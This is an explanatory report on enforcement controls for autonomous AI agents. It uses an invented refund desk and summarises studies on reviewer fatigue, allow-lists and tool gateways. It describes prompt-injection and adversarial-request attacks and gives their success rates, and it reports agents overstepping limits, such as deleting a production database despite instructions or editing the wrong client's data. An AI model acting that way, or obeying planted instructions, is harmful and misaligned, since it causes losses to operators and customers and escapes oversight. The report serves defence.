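# Controls for AI agents that act without per-action approval: allow-lists, caps, exception triggers, sampling and rollback

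## Action classes, autonomy rungs and the five controls

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and making tool calls, each of which can change something outside the model. A tool is a function that other software offers to the model, such as a database query, an email sender or a payment service. The model only produces text, so it calls a tool by writing the tool's name and arguments. The software around the model, called the harness, reads that text, runs the function and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step. *ActPlane* (2026), which describes a way to enforce rules on agents from within the operating system, treats checking rules as a major part of the harness's work.

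The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI's refers to "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's is based on the model directing its own process and tool use. The difference matters little for control, because under either definition the model's text takes effect through tool calls, and something other than the model can step in at that point.

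The most direct safeguard is per-action approval, where a person must accept each proposed action before it runs. Approval stops being a real check once there are too many actions for people to review properly. The alternative is bounded autonomy, where the agent acts without prior approval within enforced limits, and people handle exceptions and review its work afterwards.

The running example in this report is an invented shop whose support agent issues 2,000 refunds a day. The average refund is $40, so the agent pays out $80,000 a day. For simplicity, the refunds arrive evenly over 24 hours, which makes about 83 refunds and $3,333 an hour, or one refund every 43 seconds. A real shop would see peaks after a holiday or a faulty batch of goods. Each refund is one tool call with three arguments: the order number, the amount, and the card or account that receives the money. The agent can also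 look up orders, email customers and edit customer records.

### Why autonomy belongs to an action class

Those calls differ in the harm they can do and how easily it can be undone. Looking up an order changes nothing, though it can expose a customer's data. A refund moves money, and the shop may need the customer's cooperation to get it back. Sending an email can't be undone. If a person had to approve every call, they would spend most of their day on lookups, but if the agent needed no approval at all, it would be free to overwrite any record it has write access to.

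Operators can grant autonomy to an action class, which is a set of actions similar enough in effect, size and reversibility for one rule to govern them. A single tool's actions can belong to different classes. For example, a shop may use the same function to send refunds to the card that paid for the order and to a newly supplied bank account. Refunds to a new account are much more attractive to thieves, so the shop could sensibly put them in a separate class.

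*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this idea to software security. Five properties of an action determine how much autonomy an agent may have: how severe the harm is if the action is wrong, whether and how quickly someone can undo it, how the time available compares with the time a competent reviewer needs, whether an independent check exists for the property at stake, and whether an adversary can shape the inputs. For example, an agent that tests software for weaknesses may send malformed inputs to an isolated copy of a program without supervision, and may run working attacks against an isolated replica within preset bounds, but it needs explicit authorisation for each target when it acts against live production systems. Reversibility matters most. A defensive agent may cut a production machine off from the network without a person's approval only if automatic restoration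 exists and has been tested.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose granting autonomy to a whole agent rather than to particular actions. An outside body would issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which the agent may run with a given model, set of tools and environment. Such a certificate can set an upper limit, with finer rules for actions beneath it. The paper's own example needs these finer rules, because at the fourth of its five levels the user names in advance which actions will require approval, so one agent operates under at least two rules.

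*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, rates an agent separately on what it can do and what it may do. Capability sets only an upper bound on permission, much as a company may require an employee to get a signature for a job they could do alone. The framework also makes the same point about reversibility as Ghanem, since a coding agent's commits to a version-controlled repository can be rolled back but control commands sent to a chemical process cannot. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) adds that permission can lose its justification even when the agent's model, tools and credentials are unchanged. For example, if the evidence for a trading agent's good behaviour comes from calm markets, a severe disruption removes the grounds for its freedom.

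### Where bounded autonomy sits on published scales

A rung is one step on a scale of autonomy, defined by what a person does before, during and after the agent acts. Such scales are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea equipment, which human-factors researchers later refined. It also cites the levels of driving automation as an example of a scale that became a basis for regulation. Three recent scales for AI agents compare as follows.

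| Scale | Rungs, from least to most autonomy | Nearest to bounded autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | User as operator (L1), collaborator (L2), consultant (L3), approver (L4), observer (L5) | L4 |
| Ghanem | Manual (L0), advisory (L1), approved autonomy (L2), bounded autonomy (L3), full autonomy (L4) | L3 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Human "hands on" (A1), "instructions on" (A2), "eyes on" (A3), "mind on" (A4), "mind off" (A5) | A4, and part of A3 |

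Ghanem's L3 fits best in both name and substance. An accountable person authorises an envelope of reversible actions with limited consequences in advance, and the machine acts within it. A supervisor can veto or halt the machine in real time and audits a sample of its actions afterwards. Ghanem thinks most disputes about "human oversight" are really about the step from L2, where a person approves each action, to L3, where a person approves only the envelope.

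Bounded autonomy matches L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale less closely. At L4 the user is an approver, and the agent contacts them only when it cannot get past a failure, lacks a password, or needs sign-off for a consequential action. For the refund agent, this matches bounded autonomy only if the shop does not count ordinary refunds as consequential. Bounded autonomy also requires review after the fact, which is not part of the definition of L4 because the scale is based on when the agent involves its user.

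Zheng and colleagues' level A4 seems to fit the agents in this report, since people set goals and constraints, approve no individual steps and remain available for exceptions. But A4 allows irreversible actions, which Ghanem's L3 excludes. A3 also allows some unapproved actions, provided that they can be reversed or mitigated and that a person is supervising. A refund agent could therefore fall under A3 or A4, depending on how well the shop can recover a wrong payment and how closely anyone is watching.

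Neither the numbers nor the names of autonomy levels are standardised. "L4" means an agent that still asks for sign-off in one scheme and full autonomy in another. Lassiter and Bent's survey includes a scale by Morris and colleagues in which the "consultant" is the AI, whereas for Feng and colleagues the consultant is the user. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts Feng and colleagues' five levels and keeps the label "observer" for the top one, but changes what the observer does. The original observer can only read the logs and use an emergency off-switch, while the adapted one can intervene and reviews flagged exceptions. Bounded autonomy therefore looks more like L5 than L4 on the adapted scale. A vendor who calls a product "level 4" tells the buyer very little without also specifying who does what, and when.

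### The five controls, in order of time

Under per-action approval, one person judges at once whether an action is a permitted kind, whether it is too large and whether anything about it looks odd. Bounded autonomy splits that judgement into separate checks made at different times.

Two controls apply before an action runs and limit what the agent can do. An allow-list specifies the permitted tools, arguments, resources or destinations, and the system refuses or escalates anything else. A cap is an enforced upper limit on a countable quantity, such as money, records changed or calls, per action, per period or in total.

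An exception trigger is a condition that, when met, blocks the action, pauses the agent or calls in a person. It can fire on a proposed call, on the result that comes back or on a pattern across many calls. A circuit breaker is an exception trigger that halts a whole session or action class after repeated or accumulated warning signs.

The last two controls apply after the agent has acted. In sampled review, people or software check a chosen fraction of the completed actions. The rollback path is a prepared and tested way to restore the earlier state after a wrong action. Where restoration is impossible, the rollback path uses a compensating action, which offsets the earlier one without bringing back the exact prior state, such as a refund after a wrong charge. If the refund agent refunds the wrong person, the shop has to ask that person for the money back.

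People still exercise judgement, but mostly in advance and for a whole class of actions at a time. Ghanem describes the envelope as a way to move the human decision upstream. Government guidance has started to recommend parts of this arrangement. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a notice from Singapore's digital ministry, recommends limiting agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data from the outset, allowing access only to whitelisted services, and defining checkpoints at which a person must approve.

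What a control can achieve also depends on when it acts. Sampling finds errors only after they have happened, and rollback can't begin until someone notices that it is needed. The detection delay is the time between a wrong action and the moment a person or system recognises it as wrong. In the invented shop, each hour of delay adds another 83 refunds, worth $3,333 in total. If one fault affects them all, the whole sum is in doubt.

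### Instructions and enforced limits

Allow-lists and caps are by definition enforced, so much of current practice does not qualify. The easiest way to limit an agent is to write the limit into its prompt, the text the model reads before it acts. An instruction that no transfer may exceed $500 makes the model more likely to comply, but it is only part of the model's input, alongside the customer's message and whatever else the agent has read. If the model still proposes a $900 transfer, nothing blocks the payment.

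An enforced $500 limit is code that checks the amount in each proposed call and refuses the call if the amount is over $500. The check isn't affected by anything the model has read. Safin and Balta call one form of this "tool fencing", in which the tool's own validation layer rejects an out-of-bounds call before it has any outside effect.

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls limits that exist only as prompt text "Pretty Please" enforcement, and gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Even without an attacker, an ordinary error such as a missing file can lead an agent to deviate from its instructions. Attackers can also cause such failures, chiefly by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent will read. In a similar case that Ghanem discusses, the remedies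 were architectural: automatic separation of development from production data, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which the agent cannot act. A platform snapshot eventually restored the data.

In *AgentPolicyForge*, a study from AWS AI Labs, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that putting the policy in an agent's prompt prevented most violations. They used a model to write requests that would lead the agent into breaking a rule with a tool it was allowed to use, for instance by exceeding an amount limit. The agent made a violating call in 98.5% of 535 such episodes without the policy and 14.8% with it. On a second, smaller set of scenarios, the rate with the policy was 13.2%. The agent also turned down about 9% of legitimate requests.

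Every check makes these two kinds of error. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful actions that a check lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable actions that it wrongly flags. The 14.8% is a miss rate counted by episode. The researchers built every episode to produce a violation, so the figure doesn't measure how often an agent would break a rule in ordinary use. Refund desks do attract people who want money they are not owed, though, so hostile requests are a realistic case.

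Rules in the prompt were less effective in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), where they cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%, and the rate ranged from 25% to 85% depending on the model. This was partly because the rules depended on facts about the entities involved that the model could not see, so even perfect obedience would not have helped in those cases. A check outside the model can consult the organisation's records, which makes separate enforcement useful however reliable the model is.

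Prompt instructions are still useful. Baracaldo recommends them as guidance, since an agent that knows the rules will take them into account when planning and run into fewer refusals. Code also cannot enforce every rule. Shang and colleagues point out that an exact check works only if someone has encoded the rule and the necessary information is available before the action runs, and "be fair to the customer" cannot be reduced to a comparison of two numbers. For rules like that, an operator can have a second model judge each call. It helps that this model sits outside the agent, but it will still miss some violations, so an operator should not count it as a hard limit.

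An action that waits in a queue also has to be checked again when it takes effect. Shajari gives the example of a trading order that is authorised and then queued. Before a worker process submits it, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit. If the worker treats the queued order as already approved, the order goes through under the old limit. A shop that queues refunds for a payment provider needs the same second check.

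## When approving each action stops being a real check

Per-action approval is also an enforced control, because a refund can't go through until a person clicks to approve it. But the software guarantees only that someone clicks, not that they would stop a bad refund. That depends on the reviewer's working conditions, which get worse as the number of requests grows.

### What a reviewer needs

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) count human oversight as effective if it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe. An overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to step in and enough control to do so, and the organisation has to provide the time and resources. Making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it creates only an illusion of control.

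European data protection guidance lists similar conditions. The law firm Fox Rothschild includes the authority to override decisions without fear of repercussions, access to the relevant information, and expertise in *effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), its summary of a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, warns in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that a company can't escape the rules on fully automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement", for instance by having someone routinely apply automated results without influencing them.

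For an agent's actions, these requirements mean that a reviewer needs time to look, information about what the action will do, the competence to judge it, and the freedom to refuse. At the refund desk, the reviewer needs time to open the order and a screen that shows whether the shop has already refunded the order and who owns the receiving account. They also need knowledge of the refund policy and common frauds, and a manager who doesn't mind when a refusal holds up the queue.

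Reviewers can lack the information they need to judge an action even when they have plenty of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on a mode that approves everything. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that judging an action may require information that the action itself doesn't contain. For example, a $140 refund can look fine on its own but be the third one on the same order.

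The freedom to refuse an action is also a weaker safeguard when the reviewer wants the work finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that a typical user supervises the agent while using it to pursue a goal, so each careful check delays their own work.

### What 2,000 approvals a day would involve

If people at the invented shop spent 30 seconds reviewing each of its 2,000 daily refunds, the reviews would take about 16.7 hours a day. Two people working eight-hour shifts without a break wouldn't quite finish. One person working a single shift would have 14.4 seconds per refund.

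Thirty seconds is also little time to review a refund. Reading the customer's messages, opening the order and looking for earlier refunds might take five minutes, and at that pace the shop would need 167 hours of review a day, or about 21 shifts. Refunds come in every 43 seconds, so a lone reviewer who spends a minute on each falls behind by 23 an hour.

The other conditions fail too. The screen may show all the right information, but nobody can read it in 14 seconds. People who know the fraud patterns well are expensive to employ by the dozen. Refusing takes longer than approving if it means writing a reason or contacting the customer, so a growing queue discourages reviewers from refusing. And if 1% of refunds are wrong, the reviewer sees on average 99 good ones for every bad one, so nearly every careful check turns out to have been unnecessary.

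In a Business Times opinion piece, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a technology executive at the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. The language model accounted for 20 to 25%.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the largest set of figures on how people handle approvals. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask the user by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that a separate model that judges the agent's actions would replace most of those approval requests for new sessions on several subscription plans.

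Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

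Anthropic reports that the automated check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people refused 6 commands that the check allowed. Subtraction gives the remaining cells.

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only about 5% of the commands that got past the automated check. Adding their judgement to the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A reviewer who saw only the commands the check sent them might do better, with fewer to read, but the experiment didn't test that.

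The third piece of evidence comes from real use in May and June 2026. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. The model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a production database. Harmful actions at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions with the automated check.

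### How much those figures prove

The 97% is the weakest evidence of the three. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, f the share of acceptable requests that the reviewer refuses, and m the reviewer's miss rate. The approval rate is then

(1 − h)(1 − f) + h × m

and very different reviewers can produce the same value. Suppose 3% of requests are harmful and the reviewer refuses exactly those. The approval rate is 97%, and the review is perfect. Now suppose one request in a thousand is harmful and the reviewer refuses 3% of everything at random. The approval rate is still 97%, but 97% of the harmful requests go through. Most commands that a coding agent proposes are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is what careful review would produce as well.

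The 39% rejection rate for plans helps a little, since it shows that the same population of users does reject some things. But people reject plans for many reasons, often because they want the work done differently, so the rate doesn't imply that they should refuse a similar share of commands.

The tester study is much stronger, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous and could measure the miss rate directly. Its main weakness is that the testers had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose own database is at stake might read more carefully, so the 13.6% could understate what such a person would catch. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, which means the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people, and those who click fastest may be the ones who get past 50 prompts. Part of the drop could therefore reflect who the testers were rather than how tired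 they had become.

The comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different or riskier work. The percentages also count only flagged sessions. If the automated check's blocks led the safety systems to flag more harmless sessions, the harmful share would fall even if the amount of harm did not change. A model did the grading, and accounts that share their data may not be typical.

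Anthropic also sells the product, so it had a commercial reason to reduce interruptions. There is fairly good evidence that people in long sessions of routine prompts miss most of the obvious dangers, but weaker evidence about how much harm this causes in ordinary work.

### What independent studies add

Other researchers mostly agree that approval can fail badly, but their studies suggest that volume is only part of the reason. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it, can appear after very few decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong,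 inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers did much better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found something similar with a coding agent. Their 36 participants each completed six programming tasks, two of which included agent code with a defect that the visible tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Participants reviewed finished code, not permission prompts, but six tasks are hardly enough for prompt fatigue to explain the result.

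Participants seemed to pay closer attention for a short time after a visible failure. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second group had only six people, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

Practitioners also report fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so they probably overstate how careful people are.

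So far, estimates of how fatigue would affect the review of a large queue come from modelling. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% reduced this to 42%, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review. With a capacity of 50, the refund reviewer would reach the floor at the 90th refund, a little over an hour into the day. Turan assumed the shape of this decline and didn't measure it in people, so the numbers are only illustrative. The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious request among many harmless ones.

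The best evidence that people can do better comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a preregistered study of people who don't work in software. In one condition, 34 participants approved or refused every action in a simulated day of errands by an AI assistant. There were only 18 actions, each described in plain language, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for. Of the 238 decisions about those seven, participants blocked the action in 59.6% and approved it in 96 (40.3%). Most participants (88.2%) let the assistant phone the airport, but only 20.6% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

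That is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, though the two aren't directly comparable. The overreaching actions in Yan's study were mostly mild, and some participants may have welcomed them. In another condition, a model handled eight harmless actions itself and left ten for the participant, including all seven that went too far. People approved 46.1% of these seven, so cutting the queue from 18 to 10 brought no visible gain, perhaps because 18 is already few enough to read.

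*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) also gives some support to human oversight. Its 22 participants used websites with manipulative designs, sometimes alone and sometimes while watching a recording of an agent at work, which they could pause or skip. They avoided unwanted pre-selected settings in 80% of cases when overseeing the agent and in 33.3% when alone. But this compares oversight with an unaided person, not an unsupervised agent, and the agent was designed to stop and ask for confirmation at sensitive points. While overseeing the agent, participants also focused narrowly on its chosen path and noticed less of the manipulation.

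Much of this evidence comes from artificial tasks with proxy measures, which *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises as a general weakness of oversight research. Still, the studies make it unlikely that reducing the number of requests is enough, because a reviewer who has learned that the agent is nearly always right can miss an error as early as the sixth task of the day.

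### Where approval still works

Approval is most likely to be a real check when decisions are rare and the consequences are serious, and when the reviewer can see what they are. People do seem to pay more attention to serious requests when they can. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

Anthropic concedes in its earlier post that switching to the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. In its August announcement, it still recommends that people review actions themselves when an agent makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

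The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. It recommends keeping review for high-risk operations and showing the reviewer the proposed action, the data behind it and the possible consequences. If nobody responds in time, the request should go to a second reviewer or fail safely, which usually means blocking the action.

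The same guidance has a baseline that classifies all financial transactions as higher-risk operations that need strict approval. Applied literally, it would put all 2,000 refunds back in front of a person at the refund desk. The shop would do better to separate them by amount and destination. If it sent a reviewer only the refunds over $150 and those going to a new account, and these came to 20 a day, reviewing each for five minutes would take 100 minutes a day.

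### Testing a reviewer with known-bad requests

An organisation can check much of this on paper. The law firm DLA Piper describes a 2026 checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor that includes training, logs, escalation procedures and the authority to override outputs. The firm also notes that a document may place a person "in the loop" while the real workflow gives them little time. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with empirical tests of whether oversight works in a particular setting, which take more expertise to run.

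The design of Anthropic's tester study suggests a fairly simple test of the reviewer. The shop prepares refund requests that are plainly wrong, such as one for more than the order's price or one for an order already refunded. It adds these to the reviewer's normal queue at random points in the shift, with the payment step disconnected, and counts how many the reviewer refuses. If the reviewer refuses 60 out of 100, the true refusal rate is probably between about 50% and 70%.

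The shop also needs the refusal rate for ordinary requests. A reviewer who refuses 60% of the planted refunds and 2% of the rest is telling them apart. If the two rates are about equal, the approvals carry no information, whatever the overall approval rate. The shop should also compare early and late requests, since the average can look good even if the reviewer's ability to spot planted refunds drops sharply after the first hour.

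The catch rate reviewers need depends on what is at stake. Suppose 1% of the shop's refunds are wrong, which puts 20 refunds and $800 at risk each day, and reviewers cost $20 an hour. Spending 30 seconds on each refund costs $333 a day, so reviewers have to catch about 42% of the bad ones just to cover their wages. At the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's study, they would prevent $109 in losses a day. If the shop instead made 20 payments a day of $5,000 each, with the same error rate, it would expect to lose $1,000 a day, and 100 minutes of review would cost $33. Review would then pay for itself at a catch rate of just over 3%, though a shop should want a much higher rate before relying on the reviewer.

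Obvious errors are easier to catch than subtle ones, so the test result is closer to an upper limit on what the reviewer would catch in practice. Reviewers may also read more carefully if they know they are being tested. Telling them about each miss immediately could inflate the next result too, if the brief improvement that Dissanayake and colleagues saw after a visible failure is real. Asking reviewers how confident they are is no substitute for testing them, given how confident those participants were about code they had misjudged. Decision times can give an early warning between tests, particularly when people approve requests faster than anyone could read them.

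After a poor result, the shop can keep approval but send fewer requests, improve the screen or allow more time, and then run the test again. If the reviewer still misses most of the planted refunds, they may be more useful elsewhere, perhaps checking a sample of refunds afterwards. The Business Times piece notes that a checkpoint may remain necessary for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. In that case, the shop should set its other limits as if nobody were reviewing the refunds.

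## Allow-lists: naming what the agent may do

Under an allow-list, the system refuses or escalates any action that isn't listed. A block-list names forbidden actions and lets the rest through. The two differ most when someone forgets an entry. If the invented shop leaves a legitimate action off its allow-list, a customer waits and probably complains, but if it leaves a harmful action off a block-list, the action runs and the shop may not find out for weeks. When a developer connects the agent to a new tool, such as a gift-card service, a block-list lets the agent use it at once, whereas an allow-list prevents this until someone adds an entry.

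A check also needs a default for missing information. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that admits a tool call only if some rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no check ends in an error. Suppose a rule forbids a refund on an order that already has one, and the refund records fail to load. A program that treats missing records as no earlier refund would let the call through. LeanGuard treats the failed lookup as an error and refuses the call.

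### From tool names to session history

The coarsest allow-list names only tools. This is often too permissive, as Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Sapien* with the example of a user who asks an assistant to "refund the person who sent me money last week". The assistant needs one tool to list transactions and another to send money. Allowing only those two tools stops it from emailing anyone, but still lets it send any amount to any account.

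A finer allow-list restricts the arguments an action can take. It might accept only dollars as the currency, or only certain reason codes for a refund. Upper limits on amounts also restrict arguments, but they raise separate questions and belong with caps.

Resource rules limit which records a call may touch. LeanGuard's policy for a simulated retailer requires that the order belong to the authenticated customer. The checker has to look up the owner, because the order number alone doesn't show who that is. In software that several departments share, resource rules keep an agent inside one workspace. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) describes a system that takes the workspace from the application's navigation state and checks it again on the server, so the model can't set it.

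Destination rules limit where the agent may send money, messages or data. They are easy to write when the right address is fixed. When it varies, the rule can depend on where the address came from. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a banking rule that lets the agent pay only recipients who are named by the user or appear in the transaction history. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) rejects a payment recipient whose name or number appears only in untrusted material, such as a document the agent has read, but accepts the same recipient if the name or number also appears in the user's request.

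The most specific rules depend on what has already happened in the session. Sapien can require the assistant to read the transactions before sending money, and to send it only to a sender and in an amount found there. LeanGuard can require that the customer has confirmed the exact exchange. AgentCap can also forbid combinations, so that an agent with access to sensitive data can't obtain a channel to the outside in the same session. All of these rules need a trustworthy record of the session, which the gateway has to keep itself because the model's account may be wrong.

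### One refund call through a gateway

A gateway is software that sits between the agent and its tools and passes on only the calls it accepts. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) built one for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for how agents find and call tools. At the refund desk, it would work as follows.

When a session starts, the agent requests a list of tools and sends a signed token that contains its role. The gateway verifies the signature, looks up which categories of tool the role may use, and returns only the tools in those categories, so the shop's payroll and supplier-payment tools never enter the model's context.

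A customer then asks for $60 back on order 4417, on a card ending in 9921. The model proposes a refund call with those details. The gateway has already hidden the tools that aren't on the list, but it checks the tool's name again because a model can invent a name or copy one from planted text.

Uppala's second check covers only the tool, while Sohail and Haider's system also checks the arguments at this point. It tests the user's permission again, looks for missing fields and validates the values against the same rules the application applies to its human users. For the refund, the gateway would check that order 4417 belongs to the logged-in customer and that the card is the one used to pay for it.

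Here the card doesn't match, so the gateway refuses and returns the reason. The agent can propose the refund again with the original card or pass the case to a person. If everything matches, the gateway forwards the call to the payment service, using credentials that the agent never sees. The credentials must stay hidden because these systems all assume that the agent has no other route to its tools. An agent that can read the payment password from a file and run its own code can bypass the gateway.

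The checks take little time. Uppala measured a median of 1.5 milliseconds to assemble the filtered tool list on a single machine, while a model usually takes half a second to 30 seconds to respond.

### The refund agent's list

The shop's list could be short:

| Tool | When the agent may use it |
|---|---|
| Look up an order | The order belongs to the requesting customer |
| Issue a refund | The order belongs to the requesting customer, and the money goes to the payment method that paid for it |
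| Send an email | The recipient is the address on the requesting customer's account |
| Edit a customer record | The change affects only the phone number or delivery notes |

"Requesting customer" has to mean the person who logged in. If the agent could supply the customer's identity as an argument, anyone who persuaded it that they were somebody else would pass the ownership check. The shop can also remove the destination argument from the tool, so that the payment service looks up the original card and the agent cannot name a different one.

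The last row matters more than it seems to, because entries that look harmless alone can cause harm in combination. If the agent could edit payment details, it could replace the stored card and then send a refund to the "original" method. If it could change a customer's email address, it could redirect that customer's order details. Whoever writes the list therefore has to read the entries together.

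This list prevents several serious errors. An instruction planted in a customer's message can't make the agent send money to an attacker's card. If a mistyped order number matches a stranger's order, the request is refused. The agent can't pay a supplier or email a customer's history to a third party. Some legitimate requests also fail, such as a refund to a card the customer has since closed, and those go to the reviewer who handles refunds to new accounts.

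But the list still permits refunds the shop doesn't owe. A customer may falsely claim that a parcel never arrived. The order is theirs and the card is the right one, so the refund goes through. The agent may misread a 30-day return policy as 60 days. Or a customer with two orders may ask for a refund on one and get it on the other.

Sohail and Haider observed the last type of error in two of 25 trials without their limits, when the agent changed the wrong client's data. The application's own checks passed the changes because the user had permission to make them and the data were well formed. Destination rules leave a similar gap. In 8 of 288 attack runs with Yu and colleagues' banking rules, the agent diverted a planted payment to someone already in the account's history, which the rules allow.

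The allow-list is good at controlling who receives a refund, but much weaker at establishing whether they should have it. More data can partly fix this. The shop could require a carrier's record of a lost parcel, a scan of the returned goods, or the absence of an earlier refund. But no record settles whether a jacket arrived torn.

### How many attacks allow-lists stop

Uppala tested tool-level lists with a registry of 507 tools and 200 adversarial requests, each of which pointed towards a tool outside the agent's role. For example, an analytics agent would receive a message from someone claiming to be the chief financial officer and demanding an urgent refund. Between 71 and 182 tools were visible to the model at a time.

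| Model | Unauthorised calls, no list | List in the prompt only | List enforced by the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a model can't select a hidden tool and the gateway would refuse the call anyway. They don't measure how often a real gateway has bugs or a wrong entry. The models in the first column weren't told which tools to avoid, so those results are less alarming than they look. Uppala also forced the model to call a tool every time, so it could neither refuse nor ask a question. The middle column is the most informative, and it supports enforcement, since even the best of the three models broke an explicit list in 4% of adversarial cases. None of the three is among today's strongest models, so the percentages may not apply to stronger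 ones.

Limiting a model's tools can also lead it to use the wrong one. In a separate test, Uppala gave models 100 requests that their permitted tools couldn't satisfy and left them free to make no call. Behind the gateway, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of cases and Qwen in 86%, but Llama in only 29%. In the other 71%, Llama used a permitted tool that couldn't do the job. A refund agent with the same weakness might issue a refund when asked for a new delivery date, and the list would allow it.

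Tiffany and colleagues tested how much a tool list protects when an attacker already controls the agent. For each task, a language model wrote a policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent had read anything an attacker could have planted. One version was a plain list of tools, and the other was a Sapien policy with rules on arguments and history. They then checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. The test was harsh because they assumed the attacker could fool any model used to judge content along the way.

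On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short office, travel, banking and chat tasks, tool lists ruled out 82.7–86.8% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, and Sapien ruled out 93.2–95.2%. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks across 32 applications, tool lists ruled out 32.4% of 212 attacks and Sapien ruled out 64.6%.

Much of the difference between the benchmarks comes from the attacks. Many AgentDojo attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't, so leaving that tool off the allow-list is enough to stop them. Toolathlon has no attacks of its own, so the researchers wrote goals that misuse the tools each task requires. A thief who targets the shop's refund agent wants a refund, and the agent must have the refund tool, so the shop should expect results closer to Toolathlon's. The rules on ownership and destination will provide most of the protection there.

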